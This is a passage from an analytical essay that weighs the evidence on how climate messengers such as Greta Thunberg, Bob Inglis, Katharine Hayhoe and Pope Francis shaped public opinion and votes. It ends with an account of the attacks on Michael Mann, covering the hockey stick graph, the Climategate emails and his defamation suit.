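With collective efficacy held constant, familiarity with Thunberg was still associated with stronger intentions to act among liberals but not among conservatives. Conservatives who knew more about her did have slightly more collective efficacy, and through it slightly stronger intentions. The survey therefore found no sign of a backlash against her among conservatives, at least in their willingness to act. It did not test whether she changed their beliefs about warming.

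These correlations cannot show that Thunberg caused anything, because the survey questioned each person once, after she was already famous. People who were planning to join a climate rally had good reason to follow news about the strikes and learn who she was. People who follow the news closely may also be both more likely to recognize her and more politically active. To address part of this problem, the researchers also held constant how much people supported climate activists, which reduced the link with intentions from 0.15 to 0.10. That adjustment does not remove differences in how much news people follow. Familiarity is also a crude measure of exposure, since a person who had watched Thunberg's speeches could score the same as one who knew her only from Trump's insults.

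The researchers also ran the model in reverse, with intentions leading to familiarity. This version explained 9% of the variation in familiarity, while their preferred version explained 48% of the variation in intentions. They took this difference, and their preferred version's better fit to the data, as evidence for that version. But the two percentages describe different outcomes. Ideology and collective efficacy both predict intentions strongly, so a model that includes them will explain much of the variation in intentions whether or not Thunberg had any influence.

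The researchers recommended showing her speeches to some randomly chosen people and not to others, which would give much better evidence. Even then, stated intentions are a weak guide to behavior, as the follow-up of students who had seen Gore's film suggested.

### Measuring the strikes in Germany

The German research relies on election results, which record what people did. Fabel and colleagues asked whether adults voted for the Green Party more often where local young people had joined the strikes in larger numbers. Few organizers had counted their crowds, and nobody had recorded where the participants came from, so the researchers estimated both from phone data:

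1. They compiled a list of 3,906 climate protests in 2019 from local authorities, social media and the movement's website.
2. They bought anonymized data on daily journeys within and between German counties, based on the movements of one network's mobile phones.
3. They worked out how many journeys people normally made between each pair of counties on days without a protest.
4. They counted any extra journeys to a county on a protest day as participation, and credited them to the county where the journeys began.
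5. They added up each county's participation until the day before an election and compared it with the change in the Green vote since the previous election of the same kind.

Some of the extra travelers must have been going somewhere else. To check the method, the researchers compared its estimates with the attendance figures authorities had, and used it to predict how many soccer fans would travel to away matches. It did well on both tests.

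The elections were the May 2019 European election, the September 2021 federal election and ten state elections between 2019 and 2021. The Green vote share rose 0.76 percentage points more in counties where protest participation was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between counties. The party gained 5.9 points on average over these elections.

The link between strikes and Green votes could arise because environmentally minded counties produce both. Comparing changes in the vote, instead of its level, removes any difference between counties that stays constant over time. The researchers also found that in earlier elections, counties with large strikes in 2019 had not been moving toward the Greens faster than others, even after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 made many Germans worry about the environment. This is fairly strong evidence that existing environmental attitudes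 don't explain the result, but something else could still have changed in those counties in 2019.

The researchers therefore used rain as a natural experiment. In counties where it rained unusually hard on 15 March 2019, fewer people joined the first global strike, and fewer took part over the rest of the year. If the strikes won votes for the Greens, the party should have gained less in those counties. The table shows the estimated rise in the Green vote share for each standard deviation increase in participation.

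| Method | Rise in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing counties, without using rain | 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.99 |
| Using rain, allowing for similarities between nearby counties | 0.43 | 0.01 to 0.85 |
| Using rain, standard version | 2.34 | −0.15 to 4.83 |

The researchers prefer the second row because neighboring counties have similar weather and similar swings in the vote, which can inflate the standard estimate. Their reason is sound, but the result is barely statistically significant, and the standard version isn't significant. The rainfall test therefore provides modest support for a causal effect. Most of the evidence for one comes from the first row and the lack of any earlier trend.

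Maria Waldinger, one of the researchers, attributed about 7% of the Greens' gains in these elections to the strikes, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future protests influenced parents, benefitted Green Party in German elections*. Seven percent of 5.9 points is about 0.4 points, close to the rainfall estimate. The strikes helped the party, but most of its growth had other causes.

### Parents

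Fabel and colleagues used a daily telephone poll that asked 76,563 people how they had voted at the last German federal election and how they would vote now. Among people living with children under 18, the share planning to switch to the Greens was 0.46 points higher for each standard deviation of local protest participation. The poll showed no significant link among people without children at home. The effect came entirely from parents aged 31 to 55, the group most likely to have school-age children. Most of the switchers had previously voted for the country's two largest parties, the center-right Christian Democrats and the center-left Social Democrats.

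This suggests that children persuaded their parents. So does the finding that protests outside the home county, which neighbors would not have seen, were associated with a larger rise in the local Green vote than protests inside it. The strikers presumably talked about them when they got home. But this remains an inference, because the poll did not ask whether respondents' children had taken part. Parents may also have paid more attention to news about school strikes because they had children in school.

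Green members of parliament also posted more about climate change when protests in their districts were large, and local newspapers published about 9% more climate articles for each standard deviation increase in participation. These changes could have won over voters without children too, but the poll found no sign that they did.

### Repeated protests and a possible backlash

The political scientist António Valentim argues that protests work by repeatedly exposing voters to the same message. He compared how the Green vote changed in German municipalities with and without Fridays for Future protests. *The Impact of Climate-Based Natural Disasters*, a London School of Economics poster by Laffan, Mallock and colleagues (2025), reports that the Greens gained 2 to 2.5 points more in municipalities with protests, and that the effect grew as the number of protests rose to as many as 15. Climate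 Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) gives his estimate for the 2021 election as 2.16, plus roughly 0.5 for each additional protest. The fund pays for climate protests, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

Valentim's figure is larger than the one from the phone data partly because it compares places with protests to places without them. It may also be too high, because towns with strikes tend to be larger and have more young people, and the Greens may have been growing faster in such places anyway. If every extra protest added half a point, 15 protests would add more than the Greens' average gain in the county study, so the effect probably levels off.

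Valentim's further analyses suggest that repeated protests persuaded voters of the movement's policy positions but did not lead to other environmentally friendly behavior, according to the abstract of *Repeated Exposure and Protest Outcomes*. Siebler and colleagues, by contrast, say the protests persuaded people to eat less meat and take fewer flights. They also consider the effects on voters and politicians short-lived, but in the county study the link with the Green vote was about as strong in 2020 and 2021 as in 2019.

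Hussain and colleagues applied a rainfall test to the whole of Europe, comparing regions in the European election of May 2019, two months after the first global strike. Green parties did better where it had rained less on the day of the strike, but so did radical-right parties, and by more. The researchers think some voters may have disliked the protests or the disruption they caused. In the German county study, by contrast, the radical-right party Alternative for Germany lost votes where participation was high. The European analysis does not adjust for each country separately, so its results may partly reflect differences between countries that happened to be dry or wet that day. Germany may also be unusual. But these results are a reason not to assume that strikes win votes everywhere without a backlash.

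In *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, Streyczek (2025) compared people interviewed shortly before and after protests by Last Generation, a German group known for blocking roads. The protests had no measurable effect on support for the Greens or worry about the climate, though his estimates were imprecise. Both had risen a day or two before the protests began, probably because something in the news had prompted both the worry and the protests. A before-and-after poll around a school strike could mislead in the same way.

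### Thunberg's share of the effect

All the vote studies measure the effect of protests. None measures the effect of Thunberg herself, because her television appearances reached places with and without strikes. Her influence on the country as a whole could have been large. Concern about the environment rose about sixfold during the year she became famous, and she plainly gave the movement its form, because pupils elsewhere copied her strike. But the rise in concern coincided with marches, news coverage of them and growing attention from politicians. Nobody can say how much concern would have risen if another pupil had started the strikes or if Thunberg had stayed at home after the first few months.

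The strikes also spread from town to town. *Global Networks, Local Protests* (Böken, 2023) tracked protests across Europe week by week, along with the social media connections between places. It used the weather to separate cause from coincidence, and estimated that a week of protests in one place set off protests in 0.28 other places on average. At that rate, a town would need to strike for about four weeks to start one new protest elsewhere. Many towns struck repeatedly, so this spread could have sustained much of the movement, though global strike days and Thunberg's own appearances may also have mattered.

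Luisa Neubauer, the best-known German organizer, was a regular guest on television talk shows for years. Her prominence makes Thunberg's contribution in Germany still harder to isolate, but it also meant the German branch had its own spokesperson when it no longer agreed with Thunberg.

### The break over Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel, which responded with a military offensive in Gaza. Posts on the international movement's Instagram account then accused Israel of genocide and apartheid and called for the liberation of Palestine. In November Thunberg spoke at a climate demonstration in Amsterdam wearing a keffiyeh, the Palestinian scarf, and chanted, "There is no climate justice on occupied land."

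Neubauer quickly distanced herself from Thunberg. Felix Klein, the German government's commissioner against antisemitism, called Thunberg's statements hostile to Israel, and antisemitic because they implicitly denied its right to exist. *Fridays for Future in Germany has a new strategy* (2024), by the German international broadcaster DW, describes the episode as perhaps the most serious blow to the movement in Germany. In a poll that November for the newspaper Augsburger Allgemeine, almost two-thirds of Germans said Fridays for Future had failed, and less than a quarter thought it had a future.

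The poll shows that the movement was in poor standing, but without an earlier figure for comparison, it doesn't show that Thunberg was responsible. The poll also covered the movement's prospects, and people can sympathize with a movement they expect to fail.

Thunberg went on to campaign more directly on Gaza. In June 2025 she and 11 others tried to sail there on the Madleen with a symbolic amount of aid. The Israeli military stopped the boat, and Israel deported her. She set out again from Barcelona at the end of August with a flotilla of at least 20 vessels (Mehta, 2025, *Flotilla with Greta Thunberg on board sets sail for Gaza*). Asked about the voyage, she told reporters the story was "about Palestine".

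### Why the strikes shrank

The German branch had split from Thunberg over Gaza, but its crowds were much smaller by the next federal election. In February 2025 about 2,000 to 3,000 people joined its pre-election strike in Berlin, compared with about 20,000 before the 2021 election, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants*. Police had expected about 1,000.

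Much of the decline had causes other than Thunberg, and some of it came years before the dispute over Gaza. Siebler and colleagues say that attendance was already falling before the coronavirus pandemic, because school strikes had become familiar and reporters had lost interest in them. The pandemic then stopped the weekly mass demonstrations that the movement had built its identity on. The movement tried bicycle protests, online demonstrations and art campaigns instead, with less success.

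Last Generation took over much of the media attention from 2021 on, because it needed only a handful of people to block a road. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and high inflation made governments less willing to adopt expensive climate measures. By early 2024 Germans were more worried about war, inflation and immigration than about the climate. They had also begun to see what cutting emissions would cost them, above all in the dispute over replacing fossil fuel heating. Most still considered climate change a threat, but the parties avoided making it a central campaign issue.

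The movement's success may have contributed too. The Greens joined the federal government in December 2021, giving activists an ally in power and a less obvious opponent. Some local groups dissolved, including one in Marburg that saw no prospects left. The national organization turned to joint campaigns with the transport workers' union.

The Gaza dispute probably made it harder for the movement to recover, but its effect cannot be measured from attendance in 2021 and 2025 alone, because the war in Ukraine, the heating dispute and the break with Thunberg all came between those years. A count from the summer of 2023 would show how far the crowds had shrunk before the October attack.

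### Personal attacks and a wider cause

CAAD, a coalition of groups that campaign against climate disinformation, collected posts about the Madleen voyage for *Data Monitor June 2025* (2025). Most came from accounts known for spreading such disinformation. Many posts attacked Thunberg's character or referred indirectly to her autism, with phrases such as "doom goblin" and "Scandinavian weirdo woman". Others called her an extremist or an antisemite. A few complained that the boat ran on diesel, much as Gore's critics had complained about his electricity bill.

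CAAD sees these attacks as part of a long-running effort to discredit climate action by linking it to other divisive subjects. If so, Thunberg's choice of causes makes little difference, because the same people would insult her whatever she did. The insults of 2019, when she spoke almost only about the climate, support that. But CAAD looked mostly at accounts that were already hostile, so we can't tell from its data whether she lost supporters. The criticism in Germany came from different people, including Neubauer, who led the same movement, and Klein, who had no record of attacking it over the climate.

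Thunberg argues that the climate movement must support oppressed people. This is consistent with her early message, which presented climate change as an injustice to people who have no say in the decisions that harm them. Because she speaks as a moral witness, she might also lose authority if she stayed silent about a war she considers genocide.

Critics answer that her causes now have little to do with the climate and that some of her choices offend people who might otherwise agree with her. In July 2026 she wore the slogan "Yalla Intifada" at a protest outside a plant owned by the arms maker Rheinmetall. In *'Yalla Intifada': Greta Thunberg sparks outrage at Berlin rally*, an article for the Israeli news site ynet, Amar (2026) links the slogan to the Palestinian uprisings, which included attacks that killed more than 1,000 Israelis.

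The risk for the climate movement is that voters have to accept or reject all of a public face's causes together. The parents who moved to the Greens in 2019 came mostly from the two largest parties, and many of them may disagree with Thunberg about Israel. They could still support climate policy without her, but nobody seems to have measured how her campaigning on Gaza affected opinions on the climate. Fabel and colleagues warn that their results come from 2019, before the movement's leaders spoke publicly about other issues.

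Thunberg has also become less closely tied to the protests she inspired. In November 2026 a documentary clip showed her laughing in disbelief on learning that Fridays for Future was still demonstrating in Berlin. *Gründerin der Bewegung* (Köhne, 2026), a report in the Swiss newspaper Blick, presented this as her laughing at her successors. The director said the clip was misleading out of context and that Thunberg had been questioning whether conventional, officially permitted rallies can change policy, according to *得知自己15岁时所创组织还在抗议，“环保少女”绷不住了* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Stephen Schneider had the same trouble with a shortened quotation.

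Her doubt is compatible with the German vote studies, which show that the rallies won votes for the Greens but don't show that they produced laws. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government's climate policies were insufficient, and the Greens entered government that December. Both events followed the strikes, but the court based its ruling on the law, and the Greens owed only a small part of their gains to the protests.

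## Messengers to conservatives: Katharine Hayhoe, Bob Inglis and Pope Francis

Al Gore and Greta Thunberg had little chance of persuading American conservatives, most of whom saw them as political opponents before hearing them out. Some climate advocates have therefore looked for speakers whom conservatives regard as their own. Rode and Ditto (2021) argue that narrowing the partisan divide requires efforts to reach Republicans, skeptics and people who are not worried, because recent increases in concern have come largely from Democrats.

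Zaller's account gives some reason to expect this to work. People reject a message when they notice that it comes from the other side, and a speaker who shares their party or faith does not give them that cue. Listeners may also conclude that if one of their own accepts climate science, they can accept it too and still be good conservatives.

When Bob Inglis, a Republican from South Carolina, first entered Congress in the 1990s, all he knew about climate change was that Gore wanted action on it, and "that was the end of the inquiry for me", he recalls in Sherfinski's *U.S. climate ads by conservatives, for conservatives, shift views* (2021). In 2004, when he was preparing to run again, his 18-year-old son promised to vote for him only if he cleaned up his act on the environment. Trips to Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef with the House Science Committee then helped change his mind. He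 now tries to persuade other conservatives in what he calls "the language of conservatism".

Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist at Texas Tech University and an evangelical Christian, argues that limiting climate change is consistent with Christian values. Like Hansen, she serves as an expert witness, and she also belongs to a religious group that mostly votes Republican.

### A month of videos in two districts

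Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues tested online video ads featuring Inglis and Hayhoe in the summer of 2019 and published the results in 2021 as *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising*. According to The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters, they chose two politically competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta, and randomly assigned zip codes to receive the ads or not. The videos also featured Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general who talked about military bases threatened by rising seas, and Jerry Taylor, the Republican head of a think tank.

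An advertising company showed the videos on Facebook, YouTube and other sites for a month, targeting conservatives whom it had classified from its data as neither alarmed about climate change nor dismissive of it. People in the advertising group received about seven videos on average. The researchers surveyed 1,600 residents beforehand and a different 1,600 afterwards, of whom 540 were Republicans. The table shows the percentage who held each belief in the second survey.

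| Belief | Republicans without ads | Republicans with ads | Democrats without ads | Democrats with ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33 | 40 | 87 | 93 |
| Humans cause it | 19 | 29 | 76 | 85 |
| It will harm future generations | 25 | 41 | not reported | not reported |

Worry about global warming also rose by 13 points among Republicans who had seen the videos, according to Grist.

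These are large changes for a month of advertising, but if about half the 540 Republicans were in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of eight points. The seven-point difference in belief that warming is real is therefore weak evidence by itself, while the 16-point difference on harm to future generations is much harder to attribute to chance. The researchers had also helped develop the videos, so they had a stake in the result.

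The experiment compared the ads with no ads, not with the same script read by a Democrat or by a scientist of no known party, so it did not measure a messenger effect. The researchers say that Republicans drove the overall results, but Democrats' beliefs rose almost as much on the two questions reported for both parties. Since Inglis is a Republican, this may mean that the facts in the videos mattered more than who presented them. Or people in the zip codes that received the ads may already have been slightly more concerned about the climate, though the earlier survey should have helped the researchers detect that.

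The researchers did not follow up with participants, so they could not say how long the new beliefs lasted. They also did not measure votes or behavior. They picked mixed districts because people with politically different neighbors tend to be more persuadable, and they warned that the ads might have less effect in heavily Republican areas.

### The Pope's encyclical

On 18 June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, the first encyclical devoted to the environment. An encyclical is a teaching letter that Catholics are expected to take seriously. *Laudato Si'* endorsed the scientific consensus on climate change and called for sharp cuts in emissions. American Catholics are about evenly split between the parties, so many conservatives now had a religious leader who disagreed with their politicians about climate change.

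Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities interviewed the same 905 Americans that spring and in October, after Francis visited the United States. Among the 222 Catholics, the share who were certain that global warming was happening rose by 13 points to 44%, the Catholic magazine Commonweal reported. It rose by 6 points, to 40%, among Americans as a whole. The share of Catholics who blamed human activity barely changed, although Francis had stressed that point. Thirty-five percent of Catholics said the Pope had influenced their views, but most of those said "a little".

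Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, used the same survey to compare Catholics who went to church at least weekly with everyone else. The weekly churchgoers moved further toward thinking that government, companies and citizens should do more about warming. Those among them who had doubted warming in the spring also became more certain of it, though this result was only marginally significant. The survey included 222 Catholics, so there can't have been more than a few dozen churchgoing doubters.

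In *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016) reached a much gloomier conclusion. They interviewed 1,381 people the week before the encyclical and another 1,374 two weeks after it. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who had not. Conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives, and conservative Catholics rated the Pope as less credible on the subject. In a press release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which ran the surveys, Li said the Pope's call had "backfired" with conservatives.

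These findings can all be true, partly because they describe different people and partly because the interviews took place at different times. Churchgoing Catholics include many Democrats and moderates, whose growing support for action could raise the average for the whole group while conservatives kept their views or turned against the Pope. Li's team finished its interviews within weeks of the encyclical's publication, when conservatives were hearing objections to it. Right-leaning politicians and commentators had attacked it before it appeared, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Penn study*. The October interviews came after months of further coverage and the Pope's popular visit.

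The comparison Li's team made also does not show that the encyclical lowered anyone's concern. Tesler found that conservatives who follow political news closely were already the most skeptical about warming. They were also the most likely to have heard of the encyclical, so their lower concern may have come first. A second Annenberg study, summarized in the center's *Pope's Encyclical Boosted His Credibility on Climate Change, Especially Among Liberals*, avoided some of this problem by interviewing 602 people before and after the encyclical. It found no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was. The Pope's credibility on the subject rose, mostly among liberals. The evidence that conservatives rated the Pope as less credible is stronger than the evidence that he changed their views on climate change.

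In a late 2015 experiment reported in *Religious Elite Cues, Internal Division, and the Impact of Pope Francis'* *Laudato Si'*, Buckley (2020) randomly showed Catholic voters either a message from Francis or a similar one from unnamed environmental leaders. The Pope's message affected conservative and very religious Catholics, but no differently from other Catholics. Its effect depended instead on what people thought of Francis's leadership before the experiment, and belonging to his church was not enough to sway those who already disliked how he ran it.

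### How much of the Francis effect lasted

Landrum and Vasquez (2020), in *Polarized U.S. publics, Pope Francis, and climate change*, reviewed these studies and public polls. They found strong evidence that conservatives and liberals responded differently, and weaker evidence of a small overall increase in concern that may have been temporary.

Later polls suggest that the encyclical had little lasting effect on American Catholics' views. Before the encyclical, Catholics were about as likely as other Americans to believe in climate change. In 2022, seven years after its publication, 57% of Catholics and 57% of all American adults called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, according to Pew Research Center's *The pope is concerned about climate change*. Among Republicans, the figure was 25% both for Catholics and for the party as a whole.

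The message may also have reached too few people to have a lasting effect. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in 2015 about 40% of Catholics had heard of the encyclical, and only 23% of those had heard about it at Mass, or about one Catholic in eleven. In 2022, 41% of Catholics who attended at least monthly told Pew that sermons never discussed climate change. Parish priests, whom churchgoers see every week, might have been more persuasive than the Pope, but most stayed silent. Any campaign that wants religious leaders' help, including one about AI, would need local clergy as well as a famous figure.

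The Pope did have an effect on people who already agreed with him. Myers, Roser-Renouf and colleagues (2017), in *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans*, used the Yale and George Mason interviews to see whether people acted on their concern. Among Americans already worried about warming, those who had heard more of the Pope's message were more likely to start buying from climate-friendly companies to reward them, and more willing to join a campaign. They were not clearly more likely to start contacting officials, which takes more effort. People reported both their exposure and their actions themselves, so some of the link may come from a tendency to answer yes to survey questions.

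### A radio host, a professor and a meat tax

Carpenter and Cruz (2026), in *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning*, tested politically matched speakers on a policy conservatives would almost certainly dislike, a 10% federal tax on meat to cut greenhouse gases from livestock. They asked people for their views and, about two weeks later, randomly assigned them to receive an argument for the tax from a conservative, liberal or neutral source.

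In the first experiment, 651 people heard from an organization that described its values as conservative, liberal or bipartisan, then said how likely they were to try to convince friends and family to support the tax. Republicans as a whole were no more willing to do so after hearing from the conservative organization. Only Republicans for whom politics was a minor part of their identity responded better to it.

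In the second experiment, with 855 people, the researchers made the sources more vivid and asked only whether the tax was a good idea. Democrats liked the tax more when a liberal professor argued for it, while strong Republicans were less persuaded by him than by the other speakers. Republicans responded to the conservative speaker, a talk radio host, much as they did to the neutral speaker, the head of an agricultural company.

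This suggests that a conservative messenger may help mainly by not being a liberal one. If so, a campaign may not need Republican speakers and could do about as well with farmers, engineers or others the audience doesn't see as liberal or conservative. But a meat tax is an extreme case, and Carpenter and Cruz think conservative speakers might do better with a more moderate policy. They cite earlier work in which skeptical conservatives accepted climate proposals more readily from conservative sources. The speakers in the second experiment also used slightly different wording, which could explain part of the difference.

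The researchers also measured "oneness" by asking participants whether they would use "we" for themselves and the speaker, and by having them choose between pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. People who felt closer to the speaker changed their attitudes more. But they answered these questions after reading the argument, so agreeing with the speaker may have made them feel closer to him. The radio host had only modest success in making Republicans feel that he was one of them, perhaps because a real conservative host would not argue for a meat tax.

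### Age, looks and setting

Audiences also respond to a speaker's nonpolitical characteristics. Hine, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *More than scientists*, showed each of 581 American adults six short videos, drawn at random from about 40, in which climate scientists explained why the subject mattered to them. Viewers felt more motivated to act when the scientist was older, male, attractive or filmed outdoors in nature. These characteristics explained over 21% of the variation in how each viewer responded to different videos, while the wording explained little. Language about achievement worked better with right-leaning viewers, and language about belonging worked better with left-leaning ones.

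The study used only about 40 videos, so a few likeable older men could account for much of that pattern, and it measured how motivated people felt, not what they did. Still, the advantage of older men is a reason to be careful about crediting General Keys's effect to his uniform alone. It also makes Hayhoe a harder test of the matching idea than Keys or Inglis. The published figures for the advertising campaign do not separate the speakers' effects.

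### Ambitious parties in Germany

Rhein's *When Demand for Change Backfires*, a conference paper from the University of Hamburg, examines the danger of a reputation for wanting too much, whereas the work on matched speakers assumes that the danger is belonging to the wrong group. Rhein asked 3,200 Germans which party held the most radical position in favor of climate action, then described a climate policy for buildings. She told some participants that the policy came from the party they had named, and support was lower in that group.

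The drop was largest among people with no strong feelings about the party, so dislike of an opposing group can't be the main explanation. People mostly seemed to infer that a policy from a radical party lacked broad support in society. That could help explain why the Greens met resistance in government even to measures whose core ideas earlier, less ambitious governments had outlined.

However, the comparison group saw the policy with no party named. Naming any party might have made the policy look more partisan and less widely supported, so the experiment cannot show that the party's radicalism caused the effect. Adding a group that saw the same policy attributed to a moderate party would settle that.

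### What it cost Inglis

A messenger chosen for belonging to the audience's group is useful only while the audience still sees them as one of its own, and speaking up about climate change can end that. Conservative Catholics lowered their opinion of the Pope after he spoke up, and Inglis lost his seat.

In 2009 Inglis proposed a tax on carbon dioxide, with the revenue going to cut payroll taxes. The following June he lost a runoff for the Republican nomination to Trey Gowdy, a local prosecutor, by roughly 70% to 30%, a rare margin of defeat for a sitting member of Congress. He had also broken with his party when he opposed sending more troops to Iraq in 2007 and voted for the bank bailout in 2008, and in 2010 the Tea Party movement turned many Republican voters against incumbents. It is impossible to tell from the result how many votes he lost because of the carbon tax, but other Republicans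 in Congress could easily read his defeat as a warning.

John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, took a more cautious approach. When conservatives hear the word "climate", he told Sherfinski, "their chest tightens", because they associate it with Gore and the Green New Deal, a Democratic plan for large public spending on clean energy and jobs. In June 2021 he started a Conservative Climate Caucus in the House, which more than 50 Republicans soon joined. Utah voters elected him to the Senate in 2024. But Curtis did not want the near-total phase-out of fossil fuels that scientists say is necessary to limit dangerous warming. He preferred cleaner fossil fuels, such as natural gas exported to replace coal in China.

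Inglis asked for a carbon tax and lost his seat, while Curtis asked for much less and won higher office. Two careers in different states prove little, but they suggest that a politician risks less by saying that warming is real than by backing a costly remedy. Goldberg's videos mostly tested messages that warming is real, while Carpenter and Cruz's meat tax was a costly remedy. Inglis appeared in the videos nine years after his defeat, by then out of office. In his ad, he assured viewers that acting on the climate did not have to mean bigger government. Tesler's experiment suggests that support from Republicans still in Congress would help more, but they would also risk the most by giving it.

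## Michael Mann and attacks on individual scientists

Bob Inglis's opponents could vote him out of office, but scientists aren't elected, so people who want to weaken them usually attack their honesty. Michael Mann, a climate scientist now at the University of Pennsylvania, has faced such attacks for more than twenty years, mainly because of one graph.

### The hockey stick graph

Thermometer records covering much of the world go back only to the nineteenth century. To estimate earlier temperatures, Mann and his colleagues Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes used natural records that vary with temperature, such as tree rings, corals and layers of ice. They worked out how these records related to thermometer readings in the twentieth century, then applied the same relationship to earlier centuries. Their first paper, in the journal *Nature* in 1998, went back to 1400, and a second in 1999 went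 back to the year 1000. Its graph showed a slight cooling over most of the millennium and a steep rise in the twentieth century, like a hockey stick lying on its side with the blade pointing up.

The United Nations climate panel displayed the graph prominently in its 2001 report. It helped a wide audience understand how sharply temperatures had risen, according to NHPR's *Climate scientist Michael Mann wins defamation case against conservative writers* (2024). It also brought Mann many skeptics, according to the Associated Press' *Jury awards climate scientist Michael Mann $1 million in defamation lawsuit*. Yet the case for human-caused warming did not depend on the graph. James Hansen had made that case from thermometer records and a climate model in 1988, ten years before the graph existed.

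The best-known technical criticism came from Stephen McIntyre, who had worked in the mining industry, and the economist Ross McKitrick. Mann's team had used a standard technique called principal component analysis to reduce large sets of tree-ring series to a few common patterns. Researchers normally begin by subtracting each series' average over the whole period, but Mann's team subtracted the average of only the twentieth-century part. This makes hockey-stick-shaped series, whose recent values differ from their long-run average, appear to vary more than they do, so the technique gives them extra weight.

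In 2006 a National Academies panel agreed that the method was flawed and advised against using it, but found that it had little influence on the final curve. The panel had high confidence that the last decades of the twentieth century were warmer than any comparable period in four hundred years. It had less confidence in estimates of temperatures before 1600, but considered it plausible that recent decades were the warmest in a thousand years. It had little confidence in the team's claims that the 1990s were the warmest decade and 1998 the warmest year of that period. The graph's main conclusion therefore held up, but with more uncertainty.

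Some politicians were already more interested in the researchers than in the curve. In 2005 Joe Barton, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote to Mann and his two co-authors demanding their data, computer code and details of their funding.

### The stolen emails

In November 2009 someone hacked into servers at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit and put thousands of emails online. Skeptics presented the passages that sounded most damaging as proof of a conspiracy to fool the public (The Week, *What impact did 'Climategate' have on public opinion*).

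In the most quoted email, sent in 1999, Phil Jones (later the unit's director) wrote that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in a set of tree-ring measurements that had stopped following thermometers after about 1960, but many readers thought he was hiding a fall in temperature. The "trick" was Mann's practice of plotting thermometer readings alongside the reconstructed temperatures. For the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report, Jones had gone further, replacing the later tree-ring values with thermometer readings and drawing the combined data as a single line.

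In 2010, a House of Commons committee examined the affair, as did an independent review that the university commissioned from the former civil servant Muir Russell. The Russell review found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty or the United Nations panel's conclusions. But it criticized the scientists for resisting requests for information, and called the 1999 cover graph misleading because nothing on it explained the splice.

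Two American investigations cleared Mann. A Penn State committee unanimously found "no substance to the allegation" against him, and the National Science Foundation found no research misconduct. D.C. Superior Court's *Omnibus Order on Defendants' Post-Trial Motions* (2025), from the lawsuit he later brought, quotes both.

These findings did not satisfy Rand Simberg, a policy analyst whom Mann sued. He testified that the Penn State committee had relied on people from Penn State, who would want to protect a colleague and the university. This concern was fair, but it did not apply to the National Science Foundation, whose report he discounted partly because he thought politics would taint any government report. By that reasoning, hardly any official body could have cleared Mann. In January 2026 the conservative site Hot Air still said, in *Mann v. Steyn* (2026), that the emails had shown Mann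 "deeply involved in data manipulation schemes".

### Why opponents attack the person

An accusation that a scientist is dishonest is much easier to follow than a criticism of his method, because very few people can judge how to center a principal component analysis. The accusation is most effective when the public associates the evidence with one person, since they may not know that other researchers have reached similar results with different data.

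It also takes less work to accuse a scientist using one bad-sounding sentence from thousands of emails than to answer the accusation with an investigation. The Russell review came out about eight months after the emails did, when most reporters had moved on.

It is reasonable to ask whether a scientist is honest, because people who can't check the data have to rely on those who can. Proof that Mann had invented his figures would have been a good reason to reject his graph, but a poor reason to reject Hansen's temperature records. Attacks on a scientist's honesty mislead when people judge everyone's evidence by that one person's conduct.

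If such attacks work as a substitute for argument, they should lower trust in climate scientists generally, including among people who had no previous objection to them.

### What surveys found about trust

The surveys only partly support that prediction. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010. Americans' belief in warming, their sense of its risks and their trust in scientists had declined significantly, and the researchers concluded that the emails had contributed. But the loss of trust was mainly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans overall still trusted scientists more than any other source of information on global warming.

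Jon Krosnick, who had studied the Kyoto debate of 1997, thought even this overstated the damage. "The scientific community is overreacting to these events," he said in a Stanford news release quoted by Big Think. He suggested that cooler weather had led some people to think warming had stopped. He was partly predicting, because he had not yet measured trust again. But according to *Trust in Scientists*, by Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, trust in scientists who study the environment did not change meaningfully.

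Both results could be correct. If trust fell by ten points among a third of the population and stayed the same among everyone else, the national figure would fall by about three points, which a survey of a thousand people could easily miss. The two research teams also asked different questions at different times. Leiserowitz's team did its second survey in December 2009 and January 2010, within about two months of the leak, while the story was fresh.

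William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith used Google searches to track public interest in the scandal and found that it faded quickly. Leiserowitz and colleagues considered several possible reasons for the decline in belief, including the recession, the unusual winter weather, a new president and Congress, and less news coverage.

The emails probably gave people who were already doubtful another reason to doubt, and persuaded few others. But even a small loss of trust among conservatives widens the partisan gap.

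### Mann's lawsuit

In July 2012 an investigation criticized Penn State's leaders over their handling of Jerry Sandusky, an assistant football coach who had sexually abused children. In a post for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, Simberg suggested that a university willing to hide such crimes might also hide scientific misconduct. He called Mann "the Jerry Sandusky of climate science" and said he had "molested and tortured data". The columnist Mark Steyn referred to the post in National Review, a conservative magazine, and called Mann's research "fraudulent", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

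Mann sued both writers and their publishers that October. A court ruled for the publishers in 2021, and the case against the writers went to trial in January 2024. Mann had to prove that the statements were false and that the writers knew this or seriously doubted they were true. Simberg answered that he believed what he wrote and had read McIntyre and McKitrick's articles, the computer code behind the graph and hundreds of the emails.

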